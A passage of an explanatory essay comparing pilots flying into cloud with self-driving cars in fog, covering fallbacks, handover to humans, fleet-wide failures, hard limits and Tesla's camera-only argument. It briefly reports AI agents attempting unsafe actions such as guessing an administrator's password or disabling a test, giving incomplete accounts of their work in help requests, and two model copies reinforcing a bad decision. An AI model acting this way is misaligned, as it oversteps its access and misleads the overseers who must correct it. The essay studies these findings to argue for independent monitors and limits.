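Trained models therefore don't always persist, so a developer has to test each controller on tasks that it can't complete and on tasks that need only another try. An explicit abort action seems to help. The result on ownership suggests that passing the same notes to a fresh model wouldn't help, so a monitor should judge the current sensor data without seeing how much of the trip is complete.

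Complaints about false alarms can give a company a motive to make its detectors less sensitive, even if its software has no motives. Changing the threshold affects every trip, whereas a manager who pressures a pilot affects one flight.

### Escape

A pilot who meets cloud can often turn back towards clear air, and one with an instrument rating can fly on by instruments. A car on a motorway can't turn round, but it can usually stop, which an aeroplane in flight can't. To stop somewhere safe, though, the car needs working sensors or a fallback prepared in advance.

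Training a controller with some of its sensors missing is the closest equivalent of instrument training. *Learning to Act under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) does this for robots with several cameras. The robot's policy learns to act from whichever views remain, and the system fills in a missing view with a predicted one only when it estimates that the prediction is reliable.

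*ActFovea* (2026) adds a runtime safeguard to an existing robot policy. Objects drawn over the camera image cut the policy's success rate from 93.0% to 49.3%, and the safeguard restored it to 90.3%. When images arrived late, the safeguard raised the success rate from 76.2% to 86.0%. When the image stayed frozen, it shortened the robot's movements and then ended the task in what the paper calls a safe failure.

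A robot arm can usually stop where it is when its sensors degrade. An aircraft can't, so its designer has to provide sensors that don't depend on the outside view, and the controller has to practise using them alone. A pilot without instrument training can lose control in cloud even when every instrument is working. Similarly, an extra radar may be of little help to a model that has always relied on its cameras.

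### Deferral

A pilot alone in a light aircraft has nobody to hand over to. Air traffic control may be able to help, as in the Australian case where it used radar to guide a pilot clear of cloud, but the pilot still has to fly. An automated controller usually has a human to call on, but this helps only if the human is attentive and can see more than the controller can. In thick fog, a driver or remote operator may not be able to see any more than the controller.

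A second model isn't an adequate co-pilot either. When Barkett and colleagues had two copies of o4-mini discuss the investment as equals, the copies backed the failing division in 99.2% of trials. When one copy decided and the other only advised, the rate was 46.2%. The same model had mostly moved money away from failures when deciding alone, so discussion between equals seems to have made its decisions worse. For a vehicle, a check that uses different sensor data is likely to be more useful than a second model using the same data.

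The handover message matters too. Chen and colleagues used a language model to rate 3,149 of the agents' requests for help. Nearly all fully described the obstacle, but 35.7% gave an incomplete account of what the agent had already done and checked. Air France 447's warnings listed the consequences of the airspeed problem without naming the problem itself. A car's alert should include both the fault and the system's current state, for instance by telling the driver that the front camera has failed and that the car is still steering but can no longer detect vehicles ahead.

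### One policy in many vehicles

All 32 pilots in Wiegmann and Goh's experiment faced the same weather, and 22 continued while 10 diverted. If 32 cars ran the same software on the same sensor data, they would normally all do the same thing.

Suppose each of 1,000 cars has a 1% chance of failing on a foggy morning. If they fail independently, about ten will fail each foggy morning, and almost never more than 25. If they share a flaw that a certain kind of fog triggers, all 1,000 might work on 99 foggy mornings and fail on the hundredth. The average is the same, but a remote team that can help 25 cars at once could handle the first pattern and not the second. Waymo's backlog during the power cut was a milder case of the second pattern.

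A shared policy is also easier to correct. Waymo restricted its whole fleet on the day of the San Antonio flood, whereas no regulator could retrain every private pilot overnight. Engineers can also replay a recorded failure through the software thousands of times, which they can't do with a pilot. But an update can spread a new fault as quickly as a fix, and miles driven on the old software are weaker evidence of how the new version will perform. A company can limit the damage by updating a small part of the fleet first. It should also plan its remote staffing for times when many cars need help at once.

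### Obedience

Airline crews continue 97% of unstable approaches despite a rule against it. Conventional software with the same rule would go around every time.

This advantage disappears if the limit is only an instruction to a learned model. In Chen and colleagues' tests without the handover tool, Gemini 3.5 Flash made at least one unsafe request, such as guessing an administrator's password or disabling a test, in 18.0% of the runs that needed outside help. A limit on a vehicle should therefore be in separate, simple code that the learned part can't override, as in the Simplex design.

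The hard part is then choosing the limit and measuring whether the vehicle has reached it. A pilot can tell from the altimeter when the aircraft has reached the decision altitude. There is no equally simple measure of how degraded a camera's view is, and developers often use a detector's confidence score instead. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) discusses two studies that set their thresholds on data like the training data and then applied them in changed conditions. Neither study guarantees a miss rate in the new conditions. In one, recalibration made the confidence scores more accurate in fog, but the detector still located objects less well.

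A more observable limit for a car would be how far away it has recently been able to detect lane markings and other vehicles. UN Regulation 157 already requires a car to lower its maximum speed when its detection range shrinks. Like the air-ambulance pilots' limits on airspeed and height, such a rule replaces a judgement of visibility with a measurement.

Always following a limit also has drawbacks. The ispace lander applied its filter's limit exactly and rejected a correct altitude. When crews routinely ignore a limit, their airline at least gets a hint that it may be too strict. Software that never ignores a limit provides no such hint, so the operator has to record every time a limit takes effect and investigate whether the danger was real.

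### Are cameras enough because humans drive by sight?

Tesla's case for relying on cameras is itself a comparison with humans. Elon Musk, in a post quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, wrote that people drive with "eyes & biological neural nets", so cameras and artificial neural networks should be enough. Miller, in *Seeing Like a Sedan*, sets out the fuller argument that Musk and Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, made in 2019. With later additions, it has four parts:

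- People drive without lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, so visible light must carry enough information for driving.
- Road builders design signs, signals and markings for human sight.
- Cheap sensors allow a company to sell more cars and collect more data. In 2019, Tesla's cameras and computer added perhaps $2,000 to a car, while a Waymo may have carried over $100,000 of equipment. Tesla had over a billion miles of data and Waymo about 10 million.
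- More sensors can mean more conflict. Futurism quotes Musk asking which sensor should win when lidar or radar disagrees with the cameras.

According to Finviz, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, argued in February 2026 that the cameras already capture enough information and that the remaining problem is to extract it. The runway experiment gives this some support. The model was right on 71% of images in the heaviest artificial fog, so a poor image can contain more information than it seems to. But if mud covers the lens, software cannot recover the information the camera failed to record.

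Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, accepts part of the argument. He calls human driving a "proof of existence" and considers cameras a reasonable choice for driver assistance or for roughly matching human performance, TechRadar reports. But he objects that with weak sensors, safety stops improving too early.

#### Cameras and eyes

Human drivers show that human eyes and brains are enough to drive by sight, but a car's cameras may be worse than eyes. John Krafcik, who used to run Waymo, estimates that a car with seven five-megapixel cameras has effective vision of about 20/60 or 20/70, according to Electrek's *Waymo founder John Krafcik* (2026). At 20/60, a sign that a person with normal sight can read from 150 metres would be legible only from 50. Miller adds that eyes adapt better to darkness, and that drivers also hear sirens and feel the tyres lose grip. These objections apply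 more to particular cars than to cameras in general, since a manufacturer can fit sharper cameras, microphones and motion sensors.

#### How well people manage in fog

Miller also objects that human drivers set a low standard, with about 1.19 million road deaths a year worldwide. That total covers all weather, but the comparison needs the human crash rate in fog. Still, the argument from human vision is weakest in fog, because drivers can't see through it either.

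Aviation shows more clearly how well people can rely on vision when there is nothing to see. Pilots who fly into cloud under visual flight rules have working eyes and capable brains, yet four in five of the resulting accidents in American records were fatal. Aviation's solution was to add instruments that work without an outside view.

#### What an independent sensor adds

Fog that blinds one camera would blind a second one too. According to Miller, fog also impairs lidar but hardly affects radar. He describes Mobileye's robotaxi design, in which the car can drive using only its cameras or only its lidar and radar.

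Musk's question about disagreement between sensors is fair. When two sensors disagree, comparing them can't establish which one is wrong, as with the two angle-of-attack sensors on the 737 MAX, and false radar readings can make a car brake unnecessarily. But the car can slow down until the sensors agree, without deciding which is right. A car with only cameras avoids this conflict, but its cameras can still be wrong, and it has less chance of detecting the error.

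Waymo says its own tests support using several kinds of sensor, which its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls "indispensable". Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that visibility was far better with cameras, lidar and radar together than with any of them removed, but gives no figures. It also notes that the safety standards Waymo favours would help the company commercially.

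Crash records don't settle the question. Electrek (2026) calculates that Tesla's robotaxis crash about three times as often as human drivers, even with a safety monitor on board, but Tesla's software, maps and routes differ from Waymo's, as well as its sensors. A fairer test would be to train one version of the same software with radar and another without it, then run both through the same fog.

The argument that cameras are enough for a car because people drive by sight is reasonable in conditions where people can see. It supports treating a camera-only car like a pilot limited to visual flight rules, who can fly safely in clear weather but must stay out of cloud. Such a car needs a minimum visibility below which it won't drive, and a way to measure visibility that doesn't depend on the driving model's confidence.
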